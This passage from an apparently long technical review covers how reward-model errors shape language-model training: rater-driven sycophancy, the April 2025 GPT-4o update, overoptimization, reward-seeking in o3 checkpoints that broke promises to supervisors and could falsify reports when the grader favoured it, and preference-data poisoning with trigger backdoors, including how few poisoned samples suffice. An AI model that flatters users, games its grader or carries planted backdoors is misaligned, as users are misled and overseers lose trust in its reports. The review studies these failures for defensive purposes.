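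Answers that corrected the user had the higher average score on most prompts, but answers that agreed with the user scored higher on roughly 30% to 40%. That share was similar for all three reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. Some of the difference in scores may reflect style, since answers written to support the user probably sound warmer and more assured, and the researchers did not control for tone or length.

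They then tested whether the gap predicts what optimization does, using best-of-N selection, which samples N answers and returns the one with the highest score. This involves no training, but it shifts behavior in a similar way:

change in rate = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)),

where U is the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than the given one. Only the ranking matters here, so a tiny gap can do as much damage as a large one. If every agreeing answer scored a hair above every correcting one, and the model agreed 20% of the time, the best of 16 answers would agree 97% of the time.

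Real scores overlap much more than that, but sycophancy changed in the predicted direction. It increased with N on prompts where agreement had the higher average score and decreased on the others. The researchers used the same reward model to measure the gap and pick the answers, so this result partly follows from the method. It is still informative because they measured the gap on one model's answers and selected from another model's answers. They also found that a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than its supervised starting point, but a single pair of models can't show that the reward gap was the cause.

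### A penalty for agreeing

The most direct repair is to subtract something from the score of every answer that endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising above its starting level:

λ = β log(m₁/m₀), or zero if m₁ is below m₀.

In the 55–45 example, λ is 0.2, which cancels the score gap and returns agreement to 20%. The resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced, among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, so it keeps as much as possible of what training taught. This does not remove the sycophancy the starting model already had.

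Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of compute, and the values might not generalize to new prompts, so they also derive a single λ for a whole set of prompts. They did not test either version in training. They cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

Applying the penalty requires identifying which prompts contain a false belief and which answers endorse it. Identifying the answers is difficult because an answer can endorse a belief through what it leaves out. For example, a model asked about the leftover rice could give instructions for reheating it thoroughly without saying that the user is right.

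The cases a detector misses have a disproportionate effect because training keeps amplifying them. Suppose a detector catches 90% of agreeing answers in the 55–45 example. The other 10% carry no penalty and still gain from the score gap, so agreement rises from 20% to 29% at β = 0.1 and to 62% at β = 0.05.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

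The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favor agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

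A small change in the relative weight of reward signals can reverse the direction of training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agreement scores 0.3 lower than correction on the primary signal and 0.5 higher on user ratings. If the ratings have half the weight of the primary signal, agreement scores 0.05 lower overall, and training at β = 0.1 reduces it from 20% to 13% of responses. If the ratings have 0.7 times the weight, agreement scores 0.05 higher overall, and the same training raises it from 20% to 29%.

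OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But the trial relied on users' ratings and preferences, so it shared the bias of a reward signal built from users' ratings and was unlikely to expose the problem. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it launched the update because users had responded well. It later called the launch the wrong decision and said it would add a sycophancy evaluation.

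User ratings may be especially prone to this bias because the person who rates the answer also wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that user ratings produce more sycophancy than labels from independent raters, who don't necessarily share the user's misconception.

### Overoptimization on unfamiliar answers

In the 55–45 example, the reward model accurately reproduced the raters' bias. A reward model can also fail where the raters' labels were fine, because it is less accurate on the new kinds of answers the policy writes during training. Past some point, the reward model's score keeps rising while the answers get worse. This is called overoptimization.

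Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the standard measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and used that model to label 100,000 comparisons. They then trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these and optimized against them, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection. The true reward rose at first and later fell, even though every label was correct.

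If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas describe the true gain:

- best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gain reaches a maximum of a²/(4b) and falls back to zero at twice the distance where it peaked. The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula to results from choosing among up to 1,000 answers, and correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000.

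Optimization could reach a higher true score with larger reward models and more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times did not help. Larger policies did not overoptimize more. A KL penalty did not improve the true score at a given distance from the starting model, so it worked much like stopping training early. The researchers warn that this last result may depend on their settings.

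They also distinguish two ways a score can mislead. In the first, the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, so selecting for high scores selects partly for noise. When the two have equal variance, an extra point of score brings only half a point of quality on average. The score overstates the gain, but more optimization never makes the answers worse.

The true score usually falls only if the reward model's errors grow as answers become less like those in the labeled data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout that data, so the reward model learns to favor length and continues to favor it in answers far longer than any that raters saw. Gao, Schulman and Hilton think this kind of error caused most of the decline in true score that they measured.

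The paper suggests collecting fresh comparisons of the policy's new answers and retraining the reward model on them. Under simplifying assumptions, covering the distance d in k rounds of reinforcement learning adds b·d·log k to the true score. The experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

### Why a small average error is not enough

Developers usually check a reward model by its average error on held-out answers. This average barely reflects errors on rare answers, and optimization can make those answers common. Suppose one answer in 10,000 from the starting model is bad but gets a score 1.5 points too high, while the reward model scores all the others correctly and equally. The average error is only 0.00015 points. The bad answer makes up about 0.04% of the policy's output at β = 1, 4% at β = 0.25, and 99.7% at β = 0.1.

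When a policy is trained with a KL penalty of weight β, an answer with starting probability p comes to dominate the policy's output once its score is too high by more than about β log(1/p). The penalty therefore limits how far a given error can move the policy, but a rare answer can still dominate if its error is large enough.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that a low enough average error in the reward model guarantees a good policy. But it also proves that for any fixed level of error, however small, there are data distributions on which a reward model meets that level and the policy that maximizes its scores is still bad. Similar problems remain when training penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model. The guarantee depends on how well the data covers the answers that the policy might move toward, and testing the reward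 model on held-out answers like those in its training data doesn't measure that coverage.

### Noisy raters and groups of reward models

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) simulated human raters with a varied pool of language models and flipped a quarter of their choices at random. The win rate of a policy trained on these labels rose and then fell, as it did with human labels. Labels from a single, consistent GPT-4 rater did not produce the decline. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found a decline even with perfect labels, so noise isn't necessary for overoptimization, but it may make the decline start earlier.

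*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested ensembles, which are groups of reward models trained on the same data from different random starting points, with clean labels and with 25% label noise. The models' scores tend to be close together on familiar answers and far apart on unfamiliar ones, so a wide spread is a warning sign. Suppose three reward models score a familiar answer 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and an unfamiliar one −1, 0 and 3. The unfamiliar answer has the higher mean but the lower minimum.

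The study compared three ways of combining the reward models' scores: taking the mean, taking the minimum, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean. Under best-of-n selection, taking the minimum or penalizing disagreement prevented overoptimization, but taking the mean did not when the labels had 25% noise. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the disagreement penalty reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it.

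Training several large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead gave one network three output layers, each producing its own score. Policies trained against this network reached about the same true reward as those trained against three separate reward models.

An ensemble of reward models can't catch a mistake that all its members learned from the same raters. The ten reward models that voted on the HH-RLHF labels had this limitation. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward models but did not prevent some forms of it, because all the members made similar errors.

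### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Direct training has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the true score. Win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted them well, though a simple quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. Smaller models, and models allowed to move less far from the reference model, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

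Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a limit that applies to any method, with or without a reward model. They model the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Given M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the improvement in true reward is at most

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

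where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The formula has a simple interpretation. The best of m random draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 log m) above the average, and M comparisons can tell a policy about at most 2M answers. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't bring the policy any more than the labels support.

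Results therefore improve very slowly as labels are added. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%. In experiments over this range that treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true reward, the best achievable true reward closely followed the predicted curve.

The curve also fitted well, though less tightly, when the researchers added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels. The noise may still have done harm, because a noisy dataset can follow a curve of the same shape at a lower level. The changes were also independent of each other and fell mostly on close pairs, so the result doesn't cover biases that raters share. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted answers from a fixed model without training a policy.

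### Models that side with their grader

Besides learning particular behaviors that happen to score well, the policy might learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader will reward and producing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves the same as one that pursues the developers' aims whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

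Their method changes what a model believes about its grader and observes whether its behavior follows:

1. Write thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. For example, the grader rewards double quotation marks in code, and users want single ones.
2. Write a matching set with the two preferences swapped.
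3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same tasks, with no mention of these preferences, and measure how often each follows the grader.

The trials need to describe the grader and another authority as wanting different things. When early trials described only one authority's preference, models inferred that the others shared it, so a change in behavior didn't show whose preference the model was trying to satisfy.

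The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during one run of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. This increase was clear in two of the four evaluations the researchers examined most closely and uncertain in the other two. When the conflict did not involve the grader, the models' choices changed little.

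In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise after learning what the grader supposedly rewards, when OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

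The late version was the more honest of the two when the documents said that the grader valued honesty, so a test in which honesty appeared to earn reward would have made it look better. The gap also widened in a second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

The method correctly identified whom most of the specially trained test models were trying to please, but on three of four evaluations it failed to show that a model trained to please users favored them over the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that model. They also can't rule out that some unnoticed difference between the documents made one authority more persuasive.

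A reward-seeking model can repeat the raters' mistake on a subject without having seen a mislabeled example about it. It could know about the toxin in leftover rice and still endorse reheating, because it expects the grader to reward agreement. The o3 experiments did not test this directly, since the documents described graders of code and task completion rather than reward models trained on human comparisons. But Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work by Marks and colleagues, who used similar documents to teach a model which responses reward models score highly and found that it then gave such responses.

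## Deliberately corrupted preference labels

A rater who wants to change a model's behavior can choose which answers to mislabel. Most published attacks plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a particular cue, called the trigger. The attacker marks the worse answer as better on prompts that contain the trigger and corrupts no other labels.

Averaging labels doesn't protect against poisoned labels tied to a trigger, because honest raters never label prompts that contain the trigger. If an attacker poisons 0.5% of a dataset, the average flip rate is only 0.5%, but on prompts with the trigger it is 100%. A reward model can fit both the honest and the poisoned labels because they cover different prompts.

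### The founding experiment

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested whether one dishonest rater could make a model trained with RLHF comply with harmful requests. They poisoned up to 10% of the roughly 42,500 comparisons in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, trained reward models from Llama 2, and measured how often each reward model scored the safer answer higher. The table shows the results for the model with 7 billion parameters.

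| Share poisoned | Poisoned pairs (approx.) | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 1,276 | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 4% | 1,701 | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | 2,127 | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% |

If the trigger reversed all of the reward model's preferences, the model would be wrong wherever it had been right, and its accuracy would be about 27%. Poisoning 212 pairs therefore caused about two thirds of the drop in accuracy that a full reversal would cause, and poisoning 5% of the data caused nearly all of it. A reward model with 13 billion parameters was no safer, as its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 45.1% when 0.5% of the data was poisoned.

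Ordinary testing would not have revealed the attack. The poisoned model's accuracy on test pairs without the trigger stayed near 74%, slightly above the unpoisoned model's. Even if the trigger appeared in 0.5% of the test pairs, overall accuracy would fall by only about 0.15 points.

The policy was much harder to corrupt than the reward model. Rando and Tramèr trained policies with PPO on the same prompts, including the poisoned ones, and had a clean reward model score the answers to 224 test prompts. After one pass over the data, the trigger produced harmful answers only when at least 5% of the comparisons were poisoned. At 4%, the poisoned reward model scored the more harmful answer higher on about 70% of triggered pairs, but the policy remained safe. Poisoning 3% was enough if PPO made a second pass or if all the poisoned prompts were about one topic. The single-topic attack had little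 effect on other topics.

Policy training blocked the smaller attacks partly because the attacker no longer controlled the answers or their labels. The reward model can reward a harmful answer only after the policy writes one, which a safe starting model rarely does. More poisoned prompts give the policy more chances to write one. The formula for the optimal policy applies to each prompt separately, so the optimum doesn't depend on the share of prompts with the trigger. The 5% threshold therefore probably comes from limited training, which would also explain why a second pass helped the attack.

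Policy training stopped small attacks but made successful ones more general. After a successful attack, the trigger produced harmful answers even to prompts and topics that the attacker had not poisoned. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data, with 5% or 10% poisoned, did not have this effect.

However, the contrast with fine-tuning depends on the data. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned about 90 (2%) of the 4,500 demonstrations that taught their models to refuse harmful requests. With the trigger present, the fine-tuned models complied with over 90% of harmful test questions. The poisoned demonstrations contained full harmful answers, whereas the preferred answer in a flipped HH-RLHF pair may be nearly harmless. In one pair about ambushing a politician, both answers were evasive, so reversing the label teaches a model little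 about complying.

### Whether poisoning the reward model is enough

Rando and Tramèr's starting models had also trained on the poisoned data. They state that the attack works from a clean starting model too, but Sanderson and colleagues found otherwise in experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They counted how often a model complied with harmful questions that contained the trigger:

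- **Poisoned reward model only.** Compliance stayed near zero even with 5% of the comparisons poisoned.
- **Poisoned demonstrations only.** Clean RLHF brought compliance down to near zero.
- **Both.** With 2% of the refusal demonstrations and 5% of the comparisons poisoned, the attack largely succeeded on the larger models. The smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, resisted it.

These results fit the idea that a policy must write harmful answers before a reward model can reinforce them. A policy that learned the backdoor from demonstrations already writes such answers when the prompt contains the trigger. Rando and Tramèr's 5% threshold may therefore apply only to an attacker whose labels influence both the demonstrations and the reward model, for example when the preferred answers also serve as demonstrations.

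Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without removing it. But when they poisoned both the fine-tuning and the reward model, no clean preference training came in between, so training with the poisoned reward model may simply have failed to remove the backdoor. In another experiment, they added a round of clean DPO after the poisoned fine-tuning, and the poisoned reward model could not restore the backdoor, which supports this reading. A backdoor planted during DPO was more durable and survived the later PPO stage.

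### Whether DPO needs less poison than RLHF

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, report that an attacker can corrupt a DPO policy by poisoning 0.5% of the data, while PPO requires at least 4%. They used the same harmlessness comparisons as Rando and Tramèr, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings for Llama 2 7B when the researchers poisoned random pairs and when they chose pairs for maximum effect.

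| Share poisoned | Random pairs, 2 / 5 passes | Selected pairs, 2 / 5 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 / 2.30 | 1.79 / 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 / 2.26 | 2.09 / 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 / 2.20 | 2.50 / 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 / 3.43 | 4.18 / 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 / 2.93 | 3.98 / 4.32 |

The 0.5% figure holds only for selected pairs and long training. By GPT-4's ratings, corrupting 0.5% of pairs, chosen selectively, did about as much harm as corrupting 4% at random after five passes through the training data, but hardly any after two. With random pairs, 0.5% had no visible effect at any stage, and Pathmanathan and colleagues write that DPO needed about 4% to 5%, as PPO did. For Mistral 7B, even selected pairs had a much weaker effect at 0.5% than at 1%.

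Selecting the pairs required inside knowledge of the model, which an ordinary rater wouldn't have. The most effective pairs also differed among the three models tested. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of theirs, but Llama 2's hardly overlapped with those of either model.

Other differences between the two studies also make it unreliable to compare their percentages directly. Rando and Tramèr usually trained the policy for one pass, not two to five, and judged harm only by a clean reward model's scores. They tried poisoning the most harmful conversations, which didn't make the attack on the policy noticeably more efficient, but the selection that worked for DPO was a different one. The 0.5% figure therefore comes from an attack designed for DPO, while the 4% figure comes from one that was not designed for PPO.

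Sanderson and colleagues provide better evidence that DPO is easier to poison. In their tests, poisoning a randomly chosen 1.5% of the DPO comparisons produced harmful answers to 92.8% of triggered questions, and poisoning 2% produced them every time. Poisoning 5% of a reward model's comparisons had almost no effect on its own. When 0.5% of the refusal demonstrations (about 22 examples) were also poisoned, poisoning 1% of the DPO comparisons was enough to produce harmful answers to every triggered question. DPO appears more vulnerable in this setting, but the size of the difference depends on the models and the measure.

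Attacks without a trigger need far more corrupted labels, because these labels conflict with honest labels on the same kinds of prompts. Pathmanathan and colleagues had to poison about 25% of the data for such an attack, even when they selected which pairs to poison. This matched the effect of poisoning 50% at random.

### A theory in which DPO can be harder to move

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, study an attacker who adds invented comparisons to a clean dataset until training produces a particular target policy. The attack needs no trigger and changes the policy's behavior in general. They analyze how many comparisons the attacker must add, while Zhou and colleagues bound the damage from a given share of corrupted labels.

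Let d be the distance between the parameters of the target policy and those of the reference model, t the error the attacker will accept in that distance, and n the number of clean comparisons. Apart from rounding, an attack on DPO needs at least

λ(d − t)²/0.28 − n

poisoned comparisons. Here λ is the weight of an extra penalty for moving the policy's parameters away from the reference model. For RLHF, Nika and colleagues prove that

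(λw² + 2nw)/0.28

poisoned comparisons are enough, where w is the size of the reward model's parameters when its scores make the target policy optimal. Comparing the two, they conclude that DPO becomes less vulnerable relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the reference model.

In a simple case, this advantage comes from DPO's heavier penalty. If the reward model and the policy use the same features, then w = βd, and the two losses differ only in the penalty, which is 1/β² times as heavy for DPO. With no clean data and t close to zero, an attacker therefore needs at least 1/β² times as many poisoned comparisons against DPO as against RLHF, or 100 times as many at β = 0.1. The standard DPO loss has no such penalty. Setting λ to zero makes the lower bound negative, so the bound no longer guarantees any protection.

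The bound is also uninformative when the clean dataset is large compared with λd². With λ = 1 and the 42,537 harmlessness comparisons, d would have to exceed about 109 for the bound to require even one poisoned comparison. The proof assumes that the logarithm of each answer's probability is linear in fixed features, apart from a constant for each prompt, and that the attacker knows everything about the training setup and can invent any comparison. The bound therefore doesn't contradict the backdoor experiments. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that most other evidence on preference poisoning is experimental.

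### Differences between models and training methods

Models vary widely in how vulnerable they are to poisoned preference data, so results for one or two models can be misleading. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, mainly using DPO. One set of attacks poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF so that a trigger would make a model mention a particular company or political subject. Averaged over four such targets, the attack raised the rate of mentions by less than 1 percentage point in the most resistant model and by 82 points in the most vulnerable. Without the trigger, the rate usually changed by less than 2 points.

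Larger models were not consistently safer. Vulnerability tended to rise with size among the Qwen 2.5 models and fall among the Yi 1.5 models. The experiments on poisoned reward models by Rando and Tramèr and by Sanderson and colleagues used models of at most 13 billion parameters, so their thresholds may not apply to today's leading systems.

Fu and colleagues also report that the logarithm of the mention rate rises linearly with the share of poisoned data. If so, even very small attacks have some effect. But the fitted lines are only a rough guide. For the most vulnerable model and one company, with 3% of the data poisoned, the equation gives a mention rate of about 6% (assuming natural logarithms), while the main experiment measured about 65%.

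Corrections for randomly flipped labels offered little protection. Fu and colleagues poisoned the data to make Llama 2 7B less helpful or less harmless when a prompt contained the trigger. The average attack score was 30.0 with ordinary DPO and 28.6 with Chowdhury and colleagues' corrected version. Every label on triggered prompts favors the response the attacker wants, so the correction treats that preference as genuine, as it does a misconception that most raters share. IPO lowered the score to 22.7, but the attack still had a clear effect.

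A policy may also learn a poisoned preference without acting on it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), two models trained by DPO with 10% of the pairs poisoned came to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all of those pairs. On new prompts, they were much less consistent in writing the kind of answer the attacker wanted, possibly because DPO trains only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities.

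### Poison from ordinary users

Developers who train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update of April 2025, accept labels from people they haven't hired or screened. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated users who could send prompts and rate the answers but not write them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, using KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from ratings of single answers.

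On two-choice questions about an invented animal, the model chose the false claim 5% of the time before the attack and 51% to 65% afterward, depending on the form of the attack. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. In open-ended answers, the model repeated false facts only after the researchers poisoned 5,000 of 10,000 examples, and then only 16% of the time. Insecure code required less poisoning, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions after the standard 10% attack. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favor something it already does than to teach it a new fact.

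The paper also describes the results with DPO as comparable, but the reported rates were only 11% on two-choice questions and 5% in open-ended answers. The experiment shows that user ratings can teach a model false information, but much of the evidence comes from questions that included the false claim.

### A number or a percentage

A developer may not be able to dilute an attack by collecting more honest data, so percentages such as 0.5% and 5% can be misleading. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested dilution in pretraining in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using more text for larger models. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the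 training text.

The same pattern appeared in supervised fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when it saw a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. This is probably because clean examples without the trigger do little to contradict poisoned ones. Hillel and colleagues found that with 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, their model chose false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoning. They offer a similar explanation.

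Souly and colleagues did not test reward models or DPO. The main experiments on those methods kept dataset size fixed, so the share and the number of poisoned pairs rose together. The thresholds for a larger dataset are very different depending on whether the share or the number matters. The table gives both for a dataset of one million comparisons.

| Result with about 42,500 comparisons | If the percentage matters | If the number matters |
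|---|---|---|
| Reward model misjudges most triggered pairs (0.5%) | 5,000 pairs | 212 pairs, or 0.02% |
| DPO policy changes with random pairs (4%) | 40,000 pairs | 1,701 pairs, or 0.17% |
| RLHF policy changes after one pass (5%) | 50,000 pairs | 2,127 pairs, or 0.21% |

Rando and Tramèr thought that the percentage of poisoned data mattered more during policy training than the number of exposures to triggered prompts. Two passes with 3% poisoned data exposed the policy to triggered prompts about 2,550 times, yet the backdoor was weaker than after 2,127 exposures in a single pass at 5%. But the reward model was also less corrupted at 3%, where its accuracy on triggered pairs was 38%, compared with 28% at 5%, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the percentage.

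Newer fine-tuning experiments suggest that neither measure is enough alone. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), poisoned examples taught a model to answer one particular user in German. When the total amount of data was fixed, the effect first grew and then shrank as the poisoned share increased, so some clean data strengthened it. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B learned the behavior from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. Adding more clean data weakened the 500-example attack once the average training batch held less than one poisoned example. An attack with 1,500 poisoned examples still worked among 400,000 clean ones, and at its peak the model answered in German 42% to 62% of the time.

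If similar numbers apply to preference data, one dishonest rater could corrupt a reward model. InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors compared answers to 33,000 prompts, averaging about 825 prompts each, or 2.5% of the total. That is nearly four times the 212 pairs that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward model. However, a contractor would also need to control the prompts, as the raters for HH-RLHF did.

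## Reinforcement learning with wrong answer keys and fallible graders

In mathematics and programming, developers can often train a model by rewarding each answer that passes a check, instead of asking raters which answer they prefer. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It lets researchers see what reinforcement learning does to label errors when no reward model is fitted to human preferences. The errors are in the answer keys and test programs, which people write and sometimes get wrong, and in the checking itself.

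Most RLVR uses an algorithm called GRPO, or a close relative, which repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to one problem, for example eight.
2. A verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. It may compare the answer with a key, run the submitted program against tests, or be a language model acting as a grader.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
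4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the policy nothing.

A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, such as a program that passes the tests but fails on other inputs. A false negative is a correct answer that the verifier rejects, such as "0.5" where the key has "1/2". A wrong key can cause both. If the key gives 17 × 24 as 398, the verifier rejects the correct answer, 408, and accepts 398.

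*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. In one, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on a mathematics benchmark and accepted no wrong ones. A language model grading the same benchmark rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

### When noise slows learning and when it reverses it

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze a verifier that errs at random. A correct answer earns an average reward of 1 − FN, where FN is the false-negative rate, and a wrong answer earns FP, the false-positive rate. The difference between them is

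J = 1 − FN − FP.

If both rates equal ε, J is 1 − 2ε, the factor by which random flips shrink a preference between two answers.

Suppose half of a policy's answers to a problem are correct, and the verifier has a false positive rate (FP) of 20% and a false negative rate (FN) of 10%, so J = 1 − FP − FN = 0.7. The verifier passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, so the average reward is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.5. Correct answers then have an average advantage of about +0.7 and wrong ones about −0.7, compared with +1 and −1 under a perfect verifier. The policy still improves, but about 70% as fast.

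With a false positive rate of 60% and a false negative rate of 50%, J is −0.1. Correct answers now pass 50% of the time and wrong ones 60%. Correct answers therefore get an average advantage of −0.1 and wrong ones +0.1, so training makes wrong answers more common.

For one correct and one wrong answer, Rad and colleagues describe the change in p, the probability of the wrong answer, as

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

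where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J alone decides the direction. Above zero, noise affects the rate of learning but not its fate, since p still falls toward zero.

In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on about 10,000 Python problems, with verdicts on its solutions flipped at random, independently of one another. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of validation problems.

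| Wrong programs accepted (FP) | Correct programs rejected (FN) | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction changed where the theory predicts. But the experiment stopped after two passes through the data, with the noisy runs still behind, so it can't show that noisy training reaches the same final accuracy. The collapse at J = −0.1 was also much faster than such a weak signal should cause. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model wrote longer answers, which scored zero when they hit the length limit and so added false negatives.

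At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict the opposite, that a verifier with no false negatives does better. Their equation does explain the result if applied to early training, when about 87% of the programs were wrong. At that stage, a verifier with no false positives gives few rewards, so σ is small and dividing by it magnifies the signal. The initial push toward correct programs is then more than twice as strong as with a verifier that has no false negatives.

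The experiment had no KL penalty. Adding one makes noise change the final accuracy too. If the policy trains on raw rewards, without GRPO's normalization, the optimal policy's odds of a correct answer are the starting odds times exp(J/β). With β = 0.1, a policy that starts at 50% correct would end at over 99.9% with a perfect verifier, 95% at J = 0.3 and 27% at J = −0.1. Rad and colleagues also find that GRPO with a KL penalty settles at a level that depends on J.

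### Why a wrong key differs from random noise

The flips in that experiment were drawn independently for each answer, but a wrong key causes the same error every time. If the key lists 398 when the correct answer is 408, the verifier rejects every correct answer. FN is then 100%, and J can't be above zero on that problem, even if its average across the dataset is high. If the policy sometimes answers 398, J is negative and training reinforces the mistake. If it never does, every answer scores zero and the problem provides no training signal.

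Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call these active and inactive errors. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800 mathematics problems with each kind of error. The table shows its average score on six mathematics benchmarks, which was 24.8 before training.

| Share of keys wrong | Inactive errors | Active errors |
|---|---|---|
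| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

With 90% inactive errors, the model still learned a good deal from the few correct keys, but with 90% active errors it ended up worse than it started. The active-error test was severe because the researchers kept replacing the key with a wrong answer the model had just written, so the errors changed along with the model.

### The 2026 dispute over tolerance

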